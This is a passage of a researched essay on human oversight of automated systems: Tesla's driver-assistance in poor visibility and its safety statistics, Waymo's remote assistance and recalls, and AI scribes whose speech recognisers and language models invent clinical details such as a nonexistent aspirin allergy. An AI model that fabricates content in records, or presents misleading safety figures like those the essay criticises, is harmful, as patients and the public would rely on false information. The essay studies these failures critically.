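All of these can fail in surprising ways. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained models of the last kind on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models rated photographs of house numbers as more probable than pictures of the kind they had trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the common methods based on classifiers have a basic flaw, because an unfamiliar input may not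 seem ambiguous, and an ambiguous one may be familiar. For example, Tesla's training data may well contain plenty of fog. A foggy road would then be familiar, but the picture would still lack the information the car needs.

### Declining to act

A system with a usable confidence score can decline to act when the score is below a threshold. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage = the share of cases in which the system acts

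selective risk = the share of those cases in which it is wrong

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores are good, selective risk as well. The system in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) got its error rate on a standard image test down to 2 percent, but only by declining to answer about 40 percent of the time. A car that handed control back to the driver for that much of a journey would be hard to sell.

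This trade-off depends on how the model's confidence scores rank the cases, because the system should decline the cases it would get wrong before any others. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that the usual calibration methods do little to improve the trade-off because they rarely change the ranking. If a model is more confident about a foggy road than about an unusual junction in sunshine, rescaling both scores still leaves the foggy road ranked higher.

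Suppose the system is now a little less confident about some of the clear frames among the 1,000, and it declines the 20 with the lowest confidence, which happen to include all 5 of its errors in clear weather. Its coverage is 98 percent, and its selective risk falls from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. All the remaining errors are in the foggy frames, and it still gets half of those frames wrong. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern in real data. Declining more often raised overall accuracy but could leave some groups of cases further behind or reduce accuracy on them.

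A program that sorts photographs can leave one unsorted with little harm, because someone can look at it later. When a driver-assistance system gives up control at 70 miles an hour, the driver may not be ready to take over. Designers therefore have a reason to make such handovers rare. NHTSA asked Tesla what it had done since April 2023 to reduce needless braking and slowing in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the system miss more cases where it should have responded.

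A car can also slow down, which makes the decision less drastic. If its software can estimate how far ahead the cameras reliably detect obstacles, the car can stay slow enough to stop within that distance. NHTSA asked Tesla for FSD's maximum detection distance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Together with the car's braking distance, those figures would show how fast FSD can safely drive in each condition.

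### Tesla's defence and its safety figures

Musk argues that adding radar to cameras can make the whole system worse. When the two disagree, the software has to decide which to trust, and a false radar echo can make a car brake when nothing is in the way. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which he wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". He accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that it did exist and is now common.

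NHTSA has asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The title sounds damaging, but the contents are not public.

In April 2025 Tesla also announced "direct photon counting", which uses raw readings from the camera sensor rather than a processed image. According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla claims this eliminates the degradation that glare causes. It might well help when processing has washed out detail that the sensor recorded, but it cannot recover light that fog or dust kept from reaching the sensor.

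Tesla's broadest argument is that FSD is safer than ordinary driving. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives Tesla's North American figures as 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles. Tesla's *Article 39* reports more than 793,000 miles of engineering tests in Europe without a collision due to FSD's performance. At the North American rate, that distance would produce only about 0.15 major collisions on average, so the absence of major ones is weak evidence of safety.

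Reuters found several flaws in Tesla's comparison with other drivers. Tesla had claimed that its cars went ten times as far between crashes, but it counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, while for other drivers it counted crashes after which vehicles were towed, which are often milder. A like-for-like comparison reduced the figure to about three times. Tesla now claims seven times as far for FSD alone, still using the mismatched measures.

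Even the threefold figure does not show that FSD is safer. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 for all US vehicles, and newer cars of any make crash less. Drivers also choose when to use FSD and use it mostly on highways. Tesla acknowledges limitations in its data but maintains that the improvement is large enough to outweigh them. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calls the company's report "marketing puffery".

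Tesla counts a crash as an FSD crash only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, a rule that matters particularly for late handovers. Federal reporting rules use 30 seconds, and NHTSA chose 15 for this investigation. If a driver takes over in fog, struggles to steady the car and crashes six seconds later, Tesla does not count it as an FSD crash.

The figures also measure the car and its driver together, so FSD's record improves each time a driver corrects one of its mistakes. They average over all weather too, which can hide a high crash rate in poor visibility. If FSD crashed ten times as often per mile in poor visibility as elsewhere, and 1 percent of its miles were in poor visibility, its overall crash rate would be only 9 percent higher than its rate elsewhere.

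In a June 2026 letter, two senators urged NHTSA to make companies report miles driven and operating conditions along with crashes (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The July request covered Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not how many of those miles were in fog, dust or glare. Without that number, nobody can calculate FSD's crash rate in the conditions NHTSA is investigating.

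## Waymo's driverless cars: when the vehicle asks a person for help

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. They are Level 4 vehicles, so passengers never have to take over the driving. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, its software can send a question to a worker in an office that may be thousands of miles away. Advice given this way is called remote assistance.

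Remote assistance removes the hardest part of the job Uber and Tesla gave their drivers, which was to keep watching a machine that rarely failed. A remote agent answers specific questions as they arrive and does not watch any particular car. But the car now has to detect when it needs help, and a car that misreads a situation with high confidence may never request it.

### How a car asks

Companies distinguish remote assistance from remote driving, in which a person steers the vehicle from a distance. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks accept only information and suggestions. If nobody answers a request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's staff can take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

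Waymo's arrangement is similar to Aurora's. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026, the company said that a car sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even if it could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available agent with the right certification, who might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. A reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The car stays in control while it waits, usually resolves the situation itself before the reply arrives, and can reject the advice.

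In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent. Roughly half the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. The median time for a message to travel one way is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises Waymo for the longer delay in reaching agents in the Philippines. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but concedes that nobody has established such a limit for remote assistance. At 65 miles an hour, an extra tenth of a second adds about 3 metres to the distance a car covers while it waits. If the agent needs ten seconds to read and answer the question, the car covers 290 metres,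 so the agent's response time matters far more than the delay added by distance.

The senator's other complaint, that companies won't disclose how often their cars request help, is stronger. His office asked seven companies, and all seven refused to say. Waymo called the number confidential and argued that it isn't very informative, because the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves. That may be so, but without the number nobody outside Waymo can tell whether 70 agents are plenty or barely enough.

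For an agent to prevent a mistake, several things have to go right in turn:

chance that help prevents a mistake = chance that the car asks × chance that the answer comes in time × chance that the answer is right × chance that the car follows it

Suppose, using invented figures, that a car asks for help in 60 percent of the cases where it would otherwise make a mistake, that 95 percent of answers come in time and 98 percent are right, and that the car always follows good advice. Remote assistance then prevents about 56 percent of the mistakes. If the agents were never wrong, this would rise only to 57 percent, but if the car asked for help in 80 percent of those cases, it would rise to 74 percent.

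### Austin: the wrong answer

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

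The car had behaved correctly until the agent gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no reason for the agent's mistake. Four vehicles had already driven past the bus, which might have suggested to the agent that its signals were off. People who answer routine questions all day may also stop looking closely, though there is no evidence yet that this happened here. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff is an unlikely cause, though Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American driving licence.

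The car's ability to reject advice gave little protection. It can reject a path that would hit a cyclist if its sensors detect the cyclist, but it requests help when its evidence is unclear, and then it has little basis for rejecting the reply.

It could still give the reply less weight. Suppose the car puts the chance that the signals are active at 90 percent, and agents answer such questions correctly 95 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the signals are active after a "No" is:

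(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.32

With these invented figures, there is still almost a one-in-three chance that the car should stay where it is. Waiting causes a short delay, while driving on might kill a child. A "No" from a second agent would reduce the chance to about 2 percent, but only if the two agents make mistakes independently, which they might not if both are looking at the same poor image.

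Waymo measures how often its agents are correct and how long they take, and it withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake until the agent retrains. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed in 2025 that the programme followed the industry's recommended practice. These measures may make wrong answers rarer, but they would not stop a car from acting on one.

Waymo's cars had already been passing school buses for another reason, which the company described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had not caused this behaviour until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

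The first known case was in Atlanta on 22 September, when a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and passed near students who were getting off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo installed a fix in November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. The fix stopped the software from prioritizing the bus's progress over the duty to wait, but it could not correct a human agent who misread the signals.

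Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by late November and 24 by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix had worked, because most of the incidents the agency knew of came after Waymo had finished installing the fix (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to catch the violation, and many other cities' buses lack the cameras that Austin's buses carry for this purpose.

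### San Francisco: too many questions at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for replies added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told the cars to park and brought them back to their depots in waves.

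Seventy agents can serve 3,000 cars only because the cars do not normally all need help at once. Suppose each car asks for help once an hour, at times unrelated to the others, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. The cars then make 50 requests a minute, which keep 25 agents busy on average. The number of busy agents typically varies by about √25, or 5, so all 70 would almost never be busy at once.

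A blackout can lead hundreds of cars to request help at once. At 30 seconds per request, 70 agents can handle 140 requests a minute, so 1,000 simultaneous requests take them about seven minutes. The next junction may be dark too, so the cars may soon need help again. If 1,000 cars each drive for three minutes between requests, the overloaded agents can answer each car only once every 7.1 minutes (1,000/140), so each car drives for three of those minutes and waits for about four.

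If the agents could answer each request in 15 seconds, they would clear 280 requests a minute, and the wait would fall to just over half a minute. Halving the time per answer cuts the wait by much more than half because only requests beyond the agents' capacity form a queue. Slower answers likewise lengthen the wait disproportionately, so staffing that looks ample on an ordinary day can suddenly become inadequate.

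The real numbers were certainly different. Waymo has not published its staffing for that day or how many of its cars were affected. Many agents are certified for only some kinds of request, and cars often resolve a question without help. The fleet has also grown: Waymo's November 2026 recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, and if there were still only 70 agents on duty, each would serve about 64 of them. Waymo expects software improvements to keep reducing requests per mile. That would help on ordinary days, but the staffing needed for a blackout depends on how many cars request help at the same time.

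Smith, a legal scholar, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stationary cars were blocking others. This can create a closed loop, in which a system's outputs change the inputs it receives next. A car that stops to request help becomes an obstacle, and the car behind may then need help getting around it. Smith suspects that companies are also poor at deciding which requests to answer first. Freeing one car at the front of a jam may do more to clear it than answering five cars behind, but an agent who treats each request separately might not know which car is at the front.

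He is also concerned about what a car does while it waits for help. If it keeps moving safely or gets out of the way, the Level 4 label fits. If it stops in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably a better description, because the car depends on a person.

Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively", which means asking for confirmation less often. This is sensible if most of the confirmations were unnecessary, and Waymo notes that it introduced them out of caution when the service was young. But some of the requests may have prevented mistakes. To judge how many, an outsider would need to know how often agents had told a car not to go, and only Waymo has those records.

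### Freeways: cars that may never have asked

Driverless cars have much less time to ask a person for help on freeways. On 11 April 2026, one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

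In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the freeway incidents to its cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo does not say in the report whether any of the cars asked for help, and neither it nor the regulators appear to have disclosed this since.

The causes make it likely that at least some cars never requested help. A car that does not recognise a closure has no basis for requesting help with it. A car that detects the cones but rates another hazard as more serious might assign high confidence to the wrong choice. One passenger in the Bay Area told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, which suggests that the software was having difficulty but not that it contacted anyone.

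Asking might not have helped, because at freeway speed a car could be well inside the closure before a reply arrived. Waymo acknowledges that remote assistance is not meant for avoiding collisions in real time. As part of the recall fix, Waymo made its cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. At 25 miles an hour, a car covers about 112 metres in ten seconds, compared with 290 at freeway speed, so an answer is more likely to arrive in time to be useful. Waymo also gave agents more ability to help a car that has already entered a closure.

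The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began updating them on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, but the problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three were on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic and drove briefly onto the shoulder before officers blocked the car.

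California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A department spokesperson told KQED that repeated incursions into zones with workers and equipment posed an "imminent hazard" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The order covers passenger trips and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)). Waymo then paused freeway trips nationwide, which it had offered in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

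On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction before something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the cars for that problem on 6 November. At the end of November it still had no permanent fix for the closed lanes, and California will keep its ban until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

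### Control over a whole fleet

A remote agent controls very little, but Waymo and its regulators can change what every car does. The company owns the vehicles, so it can install new software on all of them or remove a type of road from their operating domain. It restricted freeway driving on 19 May, the day after the incidents. Tesla's regulator, by contrast, had trouble finding out which cars had received an update.

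Restricting the operating domain also works when a car's software fails to detect its own mistake. A car kept off the freeway cannot enter a freeway construction zone, even if its software would not recognise the cones. Waymo used the same approach in an earlier recall over flooding. According to NHTSA, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

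Such control depends on somebody noticing a pattern across many trips and being willing to act on it. The dates suggest that this has been the slow part:

| Problem | First known case | Waymo's response | Later cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on past stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | Software fix from 5 November | More violations in Austin, into January 2026 |
| Entering freeway closures in Phoenix | 11 April 2026 | Freeway restrictions after reviews that began on 20 April | Seven cars in the Bay Area on 18 May |
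| Entering freeway closures in the Bay Area | 18 May 2026 | Freeway restrictions on 19 May; software fix from 16 June | Eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November |

Forty-four days passed between the first known school-bus case and the start of the fix. According to NHTSA, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, so the cars drove more than 12 million miles during those 44 days. By February 2026 they were driving over four million miles a week, and the same delay would have meant about 25 million miles. As a fleet grows, its operator has to find faults faster to keep the number of miles driven with them from rising.

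The people who first notice a problem may have no power to stop it. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses. In a November 2025 email by Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA asked the company whether it would do so. Waymo declined the district's request, according to Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He thinks a human driver with dozens of school bus violations would probably have lost their licence, and proposes a points system that could similarly suspend a fleet's operations.

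Because of the freeway ban, some passengers who would have taken a Waymo will now ride with a human driver. If Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on freeways as well as on city streets, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. But it protects road workers, who can't choose which cars drive past them.

### What the crash record measures

Waymo's safety record is good. The company told Markey in its letter that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. Rivers notes that Waymo now claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes.

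The percentage compares Waymo's crashes per mile with an estimate for people driving in the same areas. Waymo sends NHTSA a description of each reportable collision and does not ask to keep it confidential, so outsiders can examine the Waymo data. Serious crashes are rare, so the percentage is based on fewer events than a comparison of all crashes would be. An error in the estimate for human drivers would also change the percentage, but only a very large error would remove an advantage of this size.

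The figure is also easier to interpret than Tesla's, because no driver sits in the car to correct its mistakes. However, remote agents may still prevent some crashes. If they prevent many, the safety record depends partly on them and might worsen if the fleet grew too large for them to support. Data on how often the cars request help, which Waymo keeps confidential, would be a first step towards finding out how much the agents contribute.

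Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, doubts that past miles reliably predict how new software will behave. He argues that if the school-bus problem was new in autumn 2025, the miles driven before then would not have revealed it. Waymo's recall report traced the behaviour to the company's August release, which supports him on this point. A release can change the behaviour of thousands of cars within weeks, whereas a human driver's habits change slowly and affect one car.

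He also roughly estimates that Waymo's cars break the law around school buses perhaps ten times as often as people do, though Waymo maintains that its cars were better than human drivers to begin with. One reader replied to Koopman that a car that is worse in a few rare situations may still be worth having if it greatly reduces deaths and injuries overall. Given the injury figures, that is a strong argument for keeping the cars on the road, but a weaker one for letting them drive past schools at pick-up time while a known fault remains, because the company could suspend those trips and keep nearly all of the benefit.

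A low crash rate bears on controllability in one way, because a car that seldom goes wrong seldom needs anyone to step in. Waymo's results suggest that its cars do better in ordinary driving than most human drivers. Removing the driver also removes the old problem of a bored person in the driving seat who stops paying attention.

But the crash rate does not measure whether people can stop the cars when they go wrong. The car in Austin hit nobody, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn's closed-lane incidents. None of these would count as an injury crash, so Waymo's injury-crash rate could be excellent even if its agents answered incorrectly or its cars drove into the cones without asking for help.

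Waymo could better measure how well remote assistance works by reviewing recorded mistakes and counting how often the car had asked for help beforehand. It could also report how many of the human answers were wrong, how long cars waited on the busiest days, and how much time passed between the first sign of each fault and the first restriction on the fleet. No federal standard governs remote assistance, and Markey's office has called for safety benchmarks before driverless-car companies expand further.

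## Speech transcription in clinics: fluent sentences nobody said

Many doctors now use software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note for them to check and sign. This is Level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the draft enters the patient's record only if the doctor approves it. Unlike a driver, the doctor does not have to react within seconds, but a wrong sentence usually reads just like a right one, and the doctor may have only memory to check it against.

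Doctors call these tools AI scribes. Typically, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a note. Either can add something nobody said.

### How a recogniser fills a silence

Older recognisers combined two separate models. An acoustic model estimated how well the sound matched a sequence of words, and a language model estimated how likely that sequence was in ordinary speech:

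score of a word sequence = P(sound | words) × P(words)

When the sound was unclear, the best-scoring words often made no sense together. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins". A reader can see the error and easily work out what the speaker said.

Newer recognisers use a single network for the whole job. The best known is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of audio. One part of the network converts the recording into numbers that represent the sound. Another part generates the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using both the sound and the tokens it has already produced:

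P(text | sound) = P(token 1 | sound) × P(token 2 | sound, token 1) × P(token 3 | sound, tokens 1 and 2) × ...

When someone speaks clearly, the sound largely determines each word the network outputs. A pause or a burst of noise carries almost no information about words, so the next word depends mostly on the earlier ones and on patterns in the training text. The network should stop there, but if it rates some word as more probable than stopping, it outputs that word, which makes a fitting next word more likely. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) notes that generating text word by word amplifies the problem. The invented sentence is fluent because the network learned from fluent text.

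The training text also affects what the network invents. Whisper sometimes adds "Thank you for watching!" to the end of a transcript, which suggests that it learned from captioned videos. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compiled a list of its most common inventions so that other software could remove them. Such a filter takes little computation, but if it deletes every "thank you", it will also delete the ones that patients said.

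### Whisper in 2023 and since

Koenecke and colleagues measured how often Whisper invented text when transcribing ordinary interviews. They took nearly 40 hours of recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection in which people talk about their lives, describe pictures or retell stories such as Cinderella. Some of the speakers have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text tended to change between runs, so they checked by hand the segments where the two transcripts differed.

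The researchers found invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4 percent. When one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", one run added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl and the other added one about egg wash. The researchers judged 38 percent of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful because they contained violence, made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or text that falsely suggested authority, such as a web address. The true rate of invented text was probably higher, because the method missed any invention that was the same in both runs.

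The segments averaged 10 seconds, so a ten-minute consultation would contain about 60. If each segment independently had a 1.4 percent chance of containing an invention, the full transcript would have a 57 percent chance of containing at least one.

The transcription system invented text in 1.7 percent of segments from speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2 percent for the control group. About 41 percent of the recorded time for speakers with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15 percent for the control group. The error is therefore systematic, since long pauses make it more likely. The invented words vary, however, so transcribing the same audio twice can expose them.

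In the spring of 2023, Whisper invented text in about 83 percent of runs on the 187 segments, but in December it did so on only 12 of them, or 6 percent. Recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing on the same segments, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because they had picked segments on which Whisper failed, and the other recognisers might have failed on different ones.

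More recent tests suggest that the problem extends beyond Whisper. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about recognising whispered speech, tested several newer recognisers on recordings of noise, for which the correct output is no text. Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR each produced text for 25 to 29 percent of the files. Whisper itself still does badly on such tests. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found that its large-v3 version produced text for 87 percent of clips without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test that put the figure at 40 percent. The rate evidently depends on the sounds, and neither figure predicts how often a recogniser would invent text in a real consultation, which is mostly speech.

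Whisper's faults may also spread to other systems. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers have trained other speech recognisers, including Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts. However, *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that Distil-Whisper invents less text than Whisper on long recordings, so the spread is not automatic.

Aparin and colleagues cut the rate of invented text from 87 percent to 27 by adjusting the network's internal values as it runs, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* reports a reduction in invented text of more than 80 percent without such a loss. Software can also remove silent stretches before transcription, but a detector strict enough to remove all the noise may also remove a frail patient's voice.

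### Whose speech it gets wrong

Recognisers also make ordinary mistakes more often with some speakers than with others. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* describes a 2020 study of five commercial recognisers, which Koenecke also worked on. The recognisers got at least half the words wrong in over 20 percent of the roughly 15-second samples from Black speakers and fewer than 2 percent of those from white speakers. The gap was wider for speakers who used more African American Vernacular English, which is consistent with a lack of such speech in the training data.

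The gap's current size is harder to determine. The 2024 Whisper study found no clear difference in how often transcripts of Black and white speakers contained invented text, but only 27 of its 437 participants were African American, too few to rule out a difference. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, still lists recognition errors for underrepresented speakers as a threat to the accuracy of notes.

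Doctors who use scribes also report uneven performance. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 used a scribe. Among the users, 31 percent associated errors with patients whose main language was not English, 21 percent with speech impairments, and 38 percent with consultations where several people were in the room, which require the software to work out who is speaking as well as what they say. These are doctors' impressions, but clinics could measure the gap by comparing notes with recordings for each group of patients.

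### What gets into the note

The language model that writes the note has more freedom than the recogniser, because it has to select, summarise and rephrase. This gives it more ways to be wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 notes that came out. Most of the consultations were recordings or transcripts from research collections, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Some of the errors they found were these:

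| In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|
| The doctor prescribes up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day, half the dose |
| The patient's answer about allergies is inaudible | The patient is allergic to aspirin |
| The doctor suggests a thumb splint and immediately changes to a wrist brace | The patient received the thumb splint |
| The doctor says on the telephone that an examination is impossible | A physical examination found a rash |
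| The patient still has to arrange a heart tracing | The clinic did the tracing that day |

The aspirin error could be dangerous, because the patient had chest pain and doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack.

Fox and colleagues used an AI model to look for errors in the notes. They then told two AI reviewers, one of them the same model, to reject each suspected error if they could reasonably defend the note. By this standard, 31 percent of notes contained at least one error. The figure fell to 25 percent when they left out invented names, sexes and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have got right. Two doctors separately checked small samples of the errors and upheld 32 out of 33.

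Fox and colleagues also showed that the measured error rate depends heavily on the standard used to review the notes. On a sample of 115 notes, the strict panel found errors in 28 percent. One of the two reviewers, working alone with the same strict instructions, found errors in 55 percent. The other found them in 97 percent when told to flag anything a reasonable reviewer would want to correct. When a hospital compares two products by their advertised error rates, the difference may therefore reflect the reviewers more than the scribes.

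One of the three scribes received a transcript instead of audio, so its notes could not contain speech-recognition errors. Errors appeared in 21 percent of its notes, compared with 40 and 42 percent for the two that processed audio. The products also differed in other ways, but the gap is a reason to test the whole system on audio.

Even when few sentences are invented, a large share of notes can contain at least one. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues, which found that 1.47 percent of 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models were invented. At that rate, if inventions were independent, a 30-sentence note would have a 36 percent chance of containing at least one.

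Doctors' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by one AI scribe company in which reviewers found invented details in 31 percent of the scribe's notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes. UW Medicine reports a test by the Veterans Health Administration in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five visits. Blinded raters scored the human notes higher every time. But those clinicians only had to write notes, whereas doctors in a clinic write them while treating the patient or afterwards from memory.

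### What doctors correct before they sign

Companies and hospitals rely on the signing doctor to catch these errors. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts and found omissions in 18 percent, invented content in 11.5 percent, and an error that could cause serious harm in 5.3 percent.

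Physicians signed 14.9 percent of 960 notes without changing a word, according to editing data. If errors were as common in these drafts as in the ones physicians rated, about a third had an error, so roughly 5 percent of all notes entered the record unedited with at least one error. The true figure could be lower, because doctors may leave a draft alone when it is correct. Among physicians using the same product, one changed an average of 1.9 percent of the words and another changed 69.3 percent.

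When doctors do edit, they mostly change the substance. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edits in 200 notes. Forty percent concerned tests and procedures, 30 percent symptoms and 27 percent medication, while few concerned style. This is good evidence that many doctors read the drafts properly, but the study included only notes that a clinician had edited and did not count the errors that remained.

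In the British survey, 41 percent of users said they corrected nearly all their notes, while 16 percent corrected a tenth or fewer. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 regular users at a Romanian hospital, most of whom drafted documents with ChatGPT rather than a scribe. On average they checked 70 percent of the drafts line by line, and those who trusted the software more checked less. This would be expected from automation complacency, although a survey cannot show that the trust came first.

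Surveys can also miss errors, because doctors can report only the ones they noticed. An invented sentence that a doctor overlooks counts as correct. The Davis figures have the same limitation, since the physicians rated drafts of their own consultations.

Editing does not guarantee a better note. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians in a simulation edited notes that an AI system had written after questioning patients. An independent panel found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care after the edits, many of which shortened the text. A doctor must recognise an invented statement to remove it, and omissions are harder to fix because nothing in the draft shows that something is missing.

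### When the recording is gone

Listening to the recording is the most reliable way to check whether someone actually said a sentence in the draft. Clinics have a good reason to delete recordings, because a thief or careless employee could expose patients' most private conversations. But once the recording is gone, the doctor has to check the draft against memory, and anyone else has to ask the patient.

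At the end of a busy day, a doctor's memory is a weak check on a draft. In the Davis pilot, physicians reviewed drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of reviews came more than 21 hours after. About two thirds of the scribe users in the British survey saw at least 26 patients a day. A doctor may clearly remember a chest pain, but not whether the fourteenth patient that day mentioned an allergy. The draft may also change what the doctor remembers, since it offers a plausible account of a partly forgotten conversation.

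If a clinic keeps the transcript but deletes the audio, it can catch only some of the errors in a note. Comparing the note with the transcript can reveal a mistake by the language model, such as the wrong paracetamol dose. But if the speech recogniser added a sentence nobody said, the transcript contains it too, and the note will appear accurate.

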